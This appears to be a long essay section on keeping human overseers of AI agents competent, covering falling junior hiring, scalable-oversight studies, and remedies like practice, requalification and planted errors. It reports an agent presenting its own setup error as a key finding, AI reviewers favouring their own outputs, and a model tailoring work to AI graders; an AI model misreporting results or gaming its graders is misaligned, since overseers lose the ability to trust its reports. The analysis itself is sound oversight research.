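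In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company hires more people with long experience "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before". He said an experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

These are shares, and the company tripled in size in a year. Over roughly the same period the technical part of its workforce shrank from 61% to 56% of the total. If these figures are close to covering the same months, the change in the number of junior technical staff is

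3 × (0.56 × 0.14) ÷ (0.61 × 0.21) ≈ 1.8

so Anthropic probably employs about 80% more junior technical staff than it did. They are now one in seven of the technical staff instead of one in five, which might even mean that each of them gets more help from seniors, if the seniors have time. But at 9% of new hires, juniors will go on shrinking as a share of the staff.

The software engineer Lorin Hochstein called the trend "both unsurprising and depressing", because an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually have no senior ones. The policy makes sense for a single company. Anthropic can hire people other companies trained, and a company that trains beginners may lose them to a competitor just as they become useful. But the policy stops working when every company adopts it. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's own measures, such as moving staff whose jobs are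 at risk into new roles, do nothing for people "not hired to begin with".

The same thing may be happening at Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and ten said they were hiring more, mainly to introduce the tools. Only two described eliminating a job that somebody held. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) attributes most of the reductions to companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed, or that left posts empty when people resigned.

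Two of Neely's interview examples are especially relevant to oversight. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after giving an agent the job of checking documents against its approval rules. So even checking jobs may not be available to beginners. Another company decided it could manage without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases with AI. Neely objects that writing such queries and defending the results teaches junior analysts what to question, which the executives may not have learned either.

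Neely calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census". *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. Two thirds of this sample therefore doesn't mean two thirds of American employers. Interviewees also had to judge how many staff their companies would have hired without AI, which nobody really knows. They had a reason to attribute a small intake to AI, since it is a more flattering explanation than a shortage of money.

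### What payroll records show

Payroll records show who actually has a job, so they don't depend on managers' explanations. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used such records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to comparison groups, as Fortune (2025) reported. Their estimate accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, so bad years at companies that employ many young programmers can't alone explain it. According to Neely, the researchers trace the gap mostly to weaker hiring and leave open how much of it AI caused.

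It is unclear how much AI has reduced graduate hiring. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that the biggest technology companies were hiring 25% fewer new graduates than in 2023, and over 50% fewer than in 2019. For every 100 graduates they hired in 2019, that implies about 67 in 2023 and 50 now. About two thirds of the fall had therefore happened by 2023, before companies could have handed much of a junior's work to AI. The figures for start-ups show a similar pattern. SignalFire mentions tighter budgets as well as better AI as reasons for the fall.

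Anthropic's research on the wider labour market also shows a less dramatic change than its hiring figures. According to TechInformed, a company paper from March 2026 found that people aged 22 to 25 were entering occupations exposed to AI at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, and some of those people may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. Fortune (2026) reports that in July Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote both of its hiring reports, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers in exposed jobs.

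McCrory's finding is compatible with the payroll evidence. Official unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work, so they miss a graduate who has gone back to university. It's also hard to tell whether someone who has never had a job belongs to an exposed occupation. A slowdown that mostly affects beginners could therefore go on for some time before it showed up in a comparison like McCrory's.

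The cause of a decline in graduate hiring matters less for the supply of future overseers than for the debate about AI and jobs. A graduate who can't get an accounting job misses the same training whether the cause is high interest rates or Claude. But if high rates caused the decline, hiring should recover when they fall, whereas it may not recover if agents are doing the work.

Weaker hiring and weaker learning also multiply each other:

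new overseers = beginners hired × share who learn the work well enough to check it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a profession used to hire 100 beginners a year and 60% of them became competent to check the work. If it now hires 60 and only 40% get that far, the number of new overseers falls from 60 to 24. Better training could make up some of the difference, but to get back to 60, everyone the profession hired would have to become competent. It may need fewer overseers by then, if agents improve enough or one person can oversee more of them. If it needs more than it has, it will find out late, because the beginners it didn't hire would have taken years to become experts.

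## Can someone oversee work they could not do?

If overseers didn't need to have learned the work, a shortage of people who have learned it would matter less. Plenty of people judge work they couldn't produce. An editor who has never written a novel can tell when a chapter drags. Many executives run hospitals without ever having treated a patient, and patients decide whether to trust a doctor. Perhaps an accountant who has forgotten how to reconcile an account, or never learned, can still oversee an agent that does it.

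But these people rely on different evidence. The editor reads the chapter, the patient mostly waits to see whether the treatment helps, and the executive looks at surgeons' records and asks other surgeons. Someone overseeing an agent may not have all of these kinds of evidence.

### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute. Similarly, if a mathematical proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, even when the proof is very long. A person then only has to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted, which still takes some mathematics but usually far less than proving it.

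In both cases, the answer comes with something that a simple procedure can confirm, but much of what agents hand over does not. A lawyer who says that a contract has a loophole can point to the clause, whereas an agent that reports no loopholes has nothing to point to, so checking its report means reading the contract about as carefully as the agent should have. A finished reconciliation is a similar claim, because it implies that no payment is in the wrong place.

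The editor has a different advantage, which is that novels are written for readers and the editor is one. If a chapter bores the editor, that is evidence that it is dull. But enjoying a physics textbook would not tell the same editor whether the physics is right. Agents write fluently, so an overseer who judges their reports as a reader will probably think well even of the wrong ones.

### Judging by results

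People can also judge work by waiting to see how it turns out. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of an eclipse. Most people couldn't calculate when the next one will happen, but on the day they can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Software tests similarly let people check code by its results, at least for the cases the tests cover.

This works only if faults become visible soon enough to act on. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, pointed out that the faults in some services never become visible. Removing an appendix is worthwhile only if it was diseased, but the patient will feel much the same afterwards either way. Similarly, a client whose tax return claims too small a deduction may never find out, since nobody is likely to tell them.

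Delay can be almost as bad. Suppose an agent posts 200 entries a week to a client's books and gets 1% of them wrong, and the errors surface at the annual audit. By then there are about 104 wrong entries, some of which will have fed into other figures. The overseer learns from the audit that something was wrong, but could have prevented most of the damage only by understanding the entries when they were posted.

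### Track records and second opinions

Someone who can't judge the work can try to judge whoever did it. Goldman lists several kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts, including their past success, their possible biases, and whether other experts agree with them.

A track record can be quite informative. If an agent completes 300 typical jobs without a fault, its true fault rate is probably below about 1% (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of jobs). But this estimate assumes that somebody could have recognised the faults. If only one fault in five is detected, the same clean record is compatible with a fault rate of about 5%. AccComp's accountants had seen seven years of apparent success and still didn't know what their program was doing.

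Agents' track records also go out of date faster than people's, because the model doing the work can be replaced. Anthropic's leading public model went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 within a few months in 2026, and a firm can't assume that faults will stay as rare, or in the same places, after such a change. The work may change too, since firms tend to give harder jobs to agents they trust.

A second opinion helps most when the second expert makes different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If they miss the same faults, 20% still get through. Two agents built on the same model probably share more of their misses than two doctors from different hospitals do.

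Rival experts can also argue in front of the person who has to decide, as they do in court. This helps a novice when one expert can point out a flaw that anybody would then recognise. If recognising the flaw takes expertise, the novice may choose the more persuasive speaker.

### Do bosses who know the work do better?

Amanda Goodall, a management researcher, has studied whether organisations do better under leaders who know the organisation's core work. Goodall's *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011) examined American hospitals ranked highly for cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by professional managers.

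*Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) used data on about 35,000 workers in the United States and Britain and found that people were happier in their jobs under competent bosses. One of its measures of competence was whether the boss could do the worker's job if necessary. But workers' happiness is a rather indirect measure of good supervision, and an overseer of AI agents can't use it.

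A study of basketball bears more directly on skill loss. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) analysed 15,000 professional games and found that former star players made the best coaches. How well a coach had played about twenty years earlier predicted the coach's success. These coaches had lost most of their physical skill by then but had apparently kept the judgement that came with it. If accounting is at all similar, a rusty accountant may remain a decent overseer for years, while a graduate who never reconciled an account would be in a much worse position. But coaches also watch games constantly and see the final scores, which must help keep their judgement current.

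All three findings are associations. A hospital that is already excellent may more easily attract a doctor to run it. Even if expert leaders cause better results, they may do so by hiring better people or earning their staff's respect rather than by catching more faults.

Executives who manage without knowing the work are a weaker precedent than they seem, because they almost always have people below them who do know it. A hospital manager can't tell a good operation from a bad one, but the hospital's surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists can, and some of them will complain. The foreman at Hamilton Standard who couldn't start his own machines had someone to call. If agents replace the people who would have complained, executives can no longer oversee the work this way. Their example therefore shows that not every overseer needs to be an expert, which is useful for designing jobs, but it doesn't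 show that an organisation can do without experts.

### What 400,000 coding sessions show

Coding agents provide a more direct test, since many of the people who direct them can't program. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. This roughly matches Braverman's division between conception and execution.

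Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner, but an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catching the month-end case it got wrong.

A session counted as a "verified success" if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if there was evidence that something went wrong, such as an error or a complaint from the user. The figures below are adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

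| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Failed with no code written, after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

A user's occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing agents, or may just be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

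Together these results suggest that domain competence matters more than coding skill. The rate of verified success was roughly twice as high for intermediates at the task as for novices, while being a software professional added about five points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the occupational figures appear to be unadjusted averages, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses may be easier to get right than an engineer's change to a large system. Still, it seems clear that many people can direct an agent to write code they couldn't have written.

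It is much less clear that they can oversee it. One problem is that the model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A session in which Claude keeps correcting the user may be going badly for reasons other than the user's lack of expertise, but the corrections would still lower the expertise rating. Most of the evidence of success came from the same transcript. Anthropic checked these ratings against automatic records and a stronger model, but couldn't observe whether anyone went on to use the code.

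The bigger problem is that success in this study doesn't mean catching faults. Two people might each run 100 sessions, 20 of which produce code with a hidden fault. The first finds 15 of the faults, gets ten fixed and gives up on the other five sessions. The second finds none and accepts all 100 sessions. If every accepted session counts as a success, the first person scores 95% and the second 100%, although the first let through five faults and the second 20. The fruit-fly run that used one fly for the whole group would probably also have counted as a success before somebody read the record.

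The same problem affects the study's most comforting result, that experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. If only an expert would notice a fault, an intermediate user confirms that everything is fine, and the transcript gives the model reading it little evidence otherwise. An expert who slipped back to an intermediate level could therefore lose more than the result suggests.

Experts know more, but their instructions also produce more work for them to check. In a typical expert session, the agent took about 12 actions and produced 3,200 words per instruction, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

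### Can AI supply the missing expertise?

An overseer who can't judge an agent's work could ask another AI system to help. Research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is called "scalable oversight". Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

Early experiments were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022), people who answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it. OpenAI later trained models to criticise code. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), these critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with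 a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

Those models are now very old, and current ones are far better at finding bugs. But false alarms are a lasting problem for an overseer without expertise. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and an AI critic flags 18 of those 20 along with 5% of the 980 correct ones. Of the critic's 67 warnings, 49 are then false. An expert can check 67 warnings much faster than 1,000 tasks, so the critic helps them a lot. But an overseer without that expertise can't tell which 18 warnings to act on, and may damage sound work by "fixing" it. As the agent improves, an even larger share of the warnings will be false unless the critic improves too.

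The early experiments also used questions whose answers the researchers could look up, or code that either had a bug or didn't. Much professional judgement can't be checked against a known answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where the only available standard is what experienced researchers think. A model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

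The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Nearly every model scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of models means little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how well each one answered it, and presumably too little to whether the research was worth doing.

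The human judgments used as the standard are also shaky. Before the discussions, agreement among the researchers was only 53%, partly because they disagreed about which techniques would work and partly because someone had misread a proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with these researchers could occasionally be right, but an overseer without expertise could not tell when.

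Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but they scored near chance on this test.

Judgement about experiments is easier to test, because an experiment produces a result. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste in experiments with that of human experts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that by late November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score of any model, but adds that the test may measure experimental design instead of taste and that leaked material may have inflated Astra's score. Even a sound score would be weak evidence about the choices that Baig and colleagues tested, which people have to settle by judgement. An overseer without expertise is most likely to need help with those choices, because no result will show whether they were right.

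*IdeaTaste* (2026) also found weak research judgement in AI agents, in a much larger study. It gave agents the literature of a research area up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in that area published in 2026. The agents fell well short, more because they chose different concrete approaches than because they missed the directions people were pursuing. The comparison measures resemblance to human choices, so a good but unusual proposal could score poorly.

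AI reviewers may also be biased towards their own work. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* had GPT-4 and two weaker models score summaries written by themselves and by others, and found that they favoured their own. GPT-4 was also much better than the other two at recognising its own writing, so this bias may not disappear as models improve. These models are old, though, and current ones may behave differently.

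For oversight, such a bias would be worse than an ordinary error rate. If a firm has one copy of a model check another copy's reconciliations, the reviewer will probably miss the same errors and may also favor the other copy's style. Using a different company's model should reduce the favoritism, though it may help less with the shared errors. An agent might even learn to tailor its work to an AI reviewer. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is the same feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe for human approval, with an AI system giving the approval.

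### What the person still has to judge

How much the overseer has to do depends on how good the available checks are. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. But Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Anyone who knows what the chart is for can see whether it is acceptable, so automating this step puts little expertise at risk.

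In another of Epoch's tasks, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The numbers were accurate, so to catch the mistake the overseer had to know that an empty answer can mean a model reached its output limit, and had to care which explanation was true before publishing.

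A good AI critic might have caught this, and later ones probably will. But catching such mistakes also requires knowing what the experiment is meant to find out. In the fruit-fly laboratory, averaging within each fly first was right because the biologists wanted to know about flies in general. If they had only wanted to know how fast the tracked bodies moved in those videos, the agent's shortcut would have been wrong for a different reason, and averaging over all the frames might have been fine. Users already make most of the planning decisions, and they can state their purpose in their instructions. But to state it precisely enough, they have to know which differences in method would change the answer.

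Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. An AI system can estimate that a set of accounts has a 2% chance of containing a serious error. Whether to file the accounts anyway depends on what an error would cost the client and who would pay for it, and the person who signs them must answer for that choice.

Finally, an employer that relies on an AI checker needs to know how good it is, and at present finding out takes people who know the work. Baig and colleagues could measure the models' judgement only because experienced researchers had first rated the proposals, argued about them and changed their minds. To find out whether it can trust an AI checker with its reconciliations, a firm needs some that a competent accountant has already worked through.

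## What keeps overseers competent and able to act?

An accountant who can recognise a bad reconciliation may still approve one because forty more files are waiting, only a manager has permission to stop the agent, or the last colleague who held up a client's accounts got into trouble for it. An employer that pays to preserve its overseers' skill will gain little if these obstacles keep them from using it.

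### What an overseer needs besides skill

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer must meet four conditions. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or the consequences. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and what would avert it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through, which someone who is exhausted or too bored to pay attention can't do. The overseer also needs fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

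Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also roughly what philosophers require before they hold someone morally responsible for an outcome. If that is right, a person who has no time to read an AI agent's work, or no way to stop it, isn't morally responsible for its faults, even if an employer has written that responsibility into the job description.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions because they think it works through the others, mostly by helping people understand what is going on. Even an expert achieves nothing if the stop button doesn't work or everyone ignores their objections by default. An overseer with only a few seconds to respond may neither understand the warning nor reach the button. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its access, order a rerun or contest a result, and to treat this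 work as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload.

Fitting intentions may be the hardest condition to arrange. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must check a hiring system for unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look less suitable on paper. An accountant whose bonus depends on closing accounts has a similar conflict whenever a file looks odd.

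Having to explain a decision can make people more careful, but it can also discourage them from objecting. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override an algorithm. This makes agreeing with the algorithm less work than disagreeing. Asking staff to also justify a random sample of the decisions where they agree would make the burden more even.

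The four conditions come from conceptual argument, and the experimental support for them is thin. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This shows that overseers feel less responsible when they are powerless, but it doesn't show that giving them power prevents crashes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests that stimulating tasks and more autonomy would help people stay attentive and want to do the job well.

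### Who sets the targets and who pays for the errors

Whether an overseer has time to check work usually depends on someone else's calculation of what checking is worth. Suppose one file in fifty contains a fault that does £5,000 of damage, and a careful check costs £15 of an accountant's time and always finds the fault. The average check prevents £100 of damage, so it is well worth doing. But if the client bears £4,500 of the damage, the average check saves the firm only £10, which is less than it costs. Managers then have a reason to set a target that leaves no time for checking, and an accountant who checks anyway will miss the target to protect the client's money. Making the firm pay for the whole loss would probably improve oversight more than a training course would.

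After an accident, the blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, except that here the human takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

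Another of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission reported that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

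The operators made the accident worse, which Elish doesn't dispute. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Workers had also followed instructions to cut corners when testing valves, to save time and money. Elish picked these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how often it occurs, but they do show that the people who decide how much time and information an overseer gets can escape most of the blame when it turns out to be too little.

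Laws that require human oversight can make this worse. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look safe. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

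Green's evidence is mostly about risk scores and face matches, which reviewers often have little way to check on the spot. Someone overseeing an agent can usually inspect its work, so oversight may be more effective. Even for one of the systems Green discusses, an evaluation found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

The objection that these policies have no measure of success applies to agents too. In a case Green discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score predicting future arrests, but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If the score must not change any sentence, there is no point in using it. Other guidance treats a decision as automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. That rule would work badly for an accurate agent. If an agent gets 20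 of 1,000 tasks wrong, a reviewer who has to reject 5% of its work to look independent must reject at least 30 correct results.

Green would instead require a government agency to justify its choice of algorithm before using it, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and to submit the justification for public approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system. A company could do something similar before it buys an agent by giving its reviewers files with known faults and measuring how many they catch at the speed it expects them to work.

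### Practising the work

The most obvious way to preserve a skill is to keep using it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that people overseeing AI agents regularly do the underlying task unaided. There is fairly good evidence that recent practice helps pilots, although most of it is correlational. But pilots' hand-flying held up better than their navigation and cross-checking, so overseers should practise the parts of the task that involve thinking. An accountant, for example, would learn more from deciding how to match a difficult set of payments than from retyping an agent's figures.

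*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests building practice into the system that assigns work. The system would "perhaps occasionally" give a person a task that an agent could do more efficiently, to maintain the person's skill. For junior staff, it would choose tasks slightly beyond what they can already do, with an agent supplying templates at first and gradually withdrawing them. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, did not test these proposals.

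Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people who see only complex cases lack the awareness that comes from routine work. Employers should therefore reserve some ordinary tasks for people too. They could sensibly start with work that is easy to check and reverse, such as a draft that stays in the office for a week, rather than payments that leave the bank the same day.

Practising without agents reduces output by a smaller share than the time it takes. For example, an accountant might complete 50 reconciliations a day with agents, or ten by hand. In a month of 20 working days, the accountant would complete 1,000 using agents throughout, or 920 with two days by hand. The second total is 8% lower, but still more than four times what the accountant could do without agents. The firm also gets 20 reconciliations done independently by a person, which it can use to test the agent. The loss would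 be larger in jobs where agents speed up the work more, but never more than the tenth of the month spent on practice.

### Requalification

Even when overseers practise regularly, their employer needs a way to check that they have kept their skills. American nuclear regulations require licensed reactor operators to complete a requalification programme, including a written examination, at least every two years and to pass an operating test every year. These tests are meant to detect lost skill. Operators must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, which helps prevent the loss, and those who fall short must work under supervision before they can take charge again.

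How much requalification improves safety is hard to measure because every licensed operator has to do it, which leaves no comparison group. It also requires simulators, instructors and people to cover missed shifts. An accounting firm could test its staff much more cheaply with an old set of accounts. At AccComp, an afternoon's test would probably have shown how little the accountants still knew about depreciation.

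The test has to include faults that people haven't rehearsed. If an employer reuses the same three faulty files each year, the test will mostly measure whether people remember them.

### Planted errors

Airport security staff look for weapons that almost never appear, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. To keep screeners alert, software at many airports occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test.

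Planted errors could do the same for people checking an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues call them "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses one might need a break, a different task or retraining. If an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 tasks and the firm adds 50 faulty files, the share of files with an error rises from 2% to almost 7%. The firm can also estimate the overseer's catch rate, which would otherwise be hard to measure. If the overseer catches 40 of the 50 planted errors, their catch rate on errors of that kind is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. With only ten planted errors, the margin would be about 25 points.

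Armstrong and Shah suggest random checks, modelled on airport security, to give people who pass on an AI tool's analysis a reason to learn the material. Otherwise, someone who doesn't understand the analysis will probably never have to defend it. They give no data on how well such checks work in offices.

Planted errors test only whether an overseer can find similar errors. An overseer who catches every wrong total may still approve an analysis that uses one fly to represent the whole group. Planting that kind of error requires someone who knows the field well, so the method depends on the expertise it is meant to protect. Someone also has to make sure the planted errors don't reach a client.

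### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing functions are meant to counter anchoring and automation bias, for example by making people record their own answer before they see the system's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested several and found that they reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than simply showing people explanations did.

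Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. This is a problem for employers, because overseers will look for ways around a step they find annoying, and companies that sell agents have little reason to include a feature their customers dislike. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, though they may need the help least.

The experiment involved short decisions with an AI recommendation, and it is not obvious how to apply its method to an agent that has worked for an hour. An accountant who reconciled the whole account before looking at the agent's version would save no time. They could instead write down the closing balance they expect and the two or three places where they think errors are most likely, then check those first. This takes a few minutes and gives them some practice. Nobody seems to know how much of the benefit this shorter method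 would keep.

Tomašev and colleagues favour a related measure, in which experts give a detailed rationale for their judgement or list in advance the ways the work might fail. They would require this only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, since people who get too many requests start approving them by habit. But agents don't always recognise when their work is uncertain. The fruit-fly analysis was an ordinary task with a plausible result, and a system that required careful review only in doubtful cases might have let it through. Some careful reviews should therefore be assigned at random.

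### Rotation between doing and checking

Mitchell and colleagues also propose moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This should reduce fatigue as well as preserve skill. They would add compulsory breaks and divide long or risky jobs among several overseers.

The evidence on rotation is mixed. The Polish endoscopists were in effect rotating, and their unaided detection rate still fell, while the better-performing Japanese endoscopists improved under a similar arrangement. Neither study compared rotation with constant use of AI, so rotation may have helped in both places. But if AI caused the Polish decline, it suggests that having days without AI isn't enough. What people do on those days, and whether they find out what they missed, may matter more.

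Rotation also creates handovers. Someone who takes over an agent's work at noon has not followed the morning's steps and may suffer from the out-of-the-loop problem, even if they did the same job by hand the day before. Handing over only between tasks would avoid much of this, but that isn't possible with an agent that runs for days.

### The wider inventory of proposals

Mitchell and colleagues list six groups of proposed measures but report no test of any of them on people overseeing AI agents. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work.

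| Group | Examples | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Recording a view first; choosing whether to see the AI's answer; verifying before a risky step | Experiments with AI recommendations |
| Design of decisions | Limits on what the agent may do alone; reviewing a batch of changes together; automatic pre-checks | Everyday use with coding agents, without a comparison of results |
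| Monitoring of oversight | Planted errors; review times; rates of disagreement; later audits | Airport practice and laboratory search tasks |
| Training and exercises | Unaided practice; learning to recognise typical faults and lapses of attention | Pilots' recent practice and studies of skill retention |
| Workload | Breaks; rotation; shared shifts | Mixed results from colonoscopy, for rotation only |
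| Design of roles | Choosing overseers who know the work; keeping them independent of whoever benefits from approval; dropping volume targets | Conceptual argument |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures. They point out that breaks, rotation, independent roles, planted errors and audits don't rely on the overseer's judgement in the moment. These measures should therefore keep working when the overseer is tired or out of practice, which is a good reason to prefer them to an on-screen warning to be careful.

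Some monitoring measures are hard to interpret on their own. If an overseer approves files faster each month, they may be losing interest or getting better at the job. A falling rate of disagreement could mean complacency or a better agent. Planted errors help interpret both measures, because an overseer who speeds up and still catches them is probably fine.

Waymo and May Mobility already use some of these measures with their remote staff, but neither company has disclosed results showing whether the measures reduce mistakes. Armstrong and Shah note that some regulated manufacturers may still want a person to inspect parts alongside a computer-vision system. That would keep the inspector in practice, provided they look at the part before seeing the system's result.

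### Cost, surveillance and skills worth losing

All of these measures slow work down, while employers buy agents to speed it up. Passi and Singh acknowledge that agents lose much of their value if people have to review every action. A firm that pays for practice and careful checks may lose business to one that doesn't, especially if clients can't tell the difference. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar competition between agents, which could win work by skipping expensive safety checks. They propose compulsory minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions. The same reasoning supports minimum standards for human overseers, set by a regulator or a profession, because no firm would then lose business to competitors by meeting them.

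Monitoring overseers is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit. An employer could collect data on missed errors to decide who needs a break, then use it to set bonuses. Overseers would then have a reason to hunt for planted errors and neglect real ones. The records could also make overseers easier to blame, since a company could answer a lawsuit by showing that its overseer had missed errors in three test files that month. An employer that wants honest results could report catch rates by team and keep individual scores out of pay and disciplinary decisions. It could also record how much time each overseer had, so that the same data could serve as evidence against an unreasonable target.

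Perhaps some skills aren't worth keeping. Few people would insist that accountants practise long division, since calculators are reliable and a wildly wrong result is easy to spot. Green thinks that machines should make most decisions where little discretion is needed and an algorithm has proved trustworthy, and that too much human involvement could make the results worse. It would be wasteful to preserve a skill for the sake of oversight that adds errors.

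It is hard to know which skills have become unnecessary. AccComp lost its knowledge of depreciation without ever deciding to give it up. Before deliberately giving up a skill, a firm could test whether people who have it catch more planted faults than people who don't, given the same tools and time. If both groups do equally well, the skill probably isn't helping them check. The firm might still want to keep a few people who have it, in case the agent becomes unavailable and someone has to rebuild the work.
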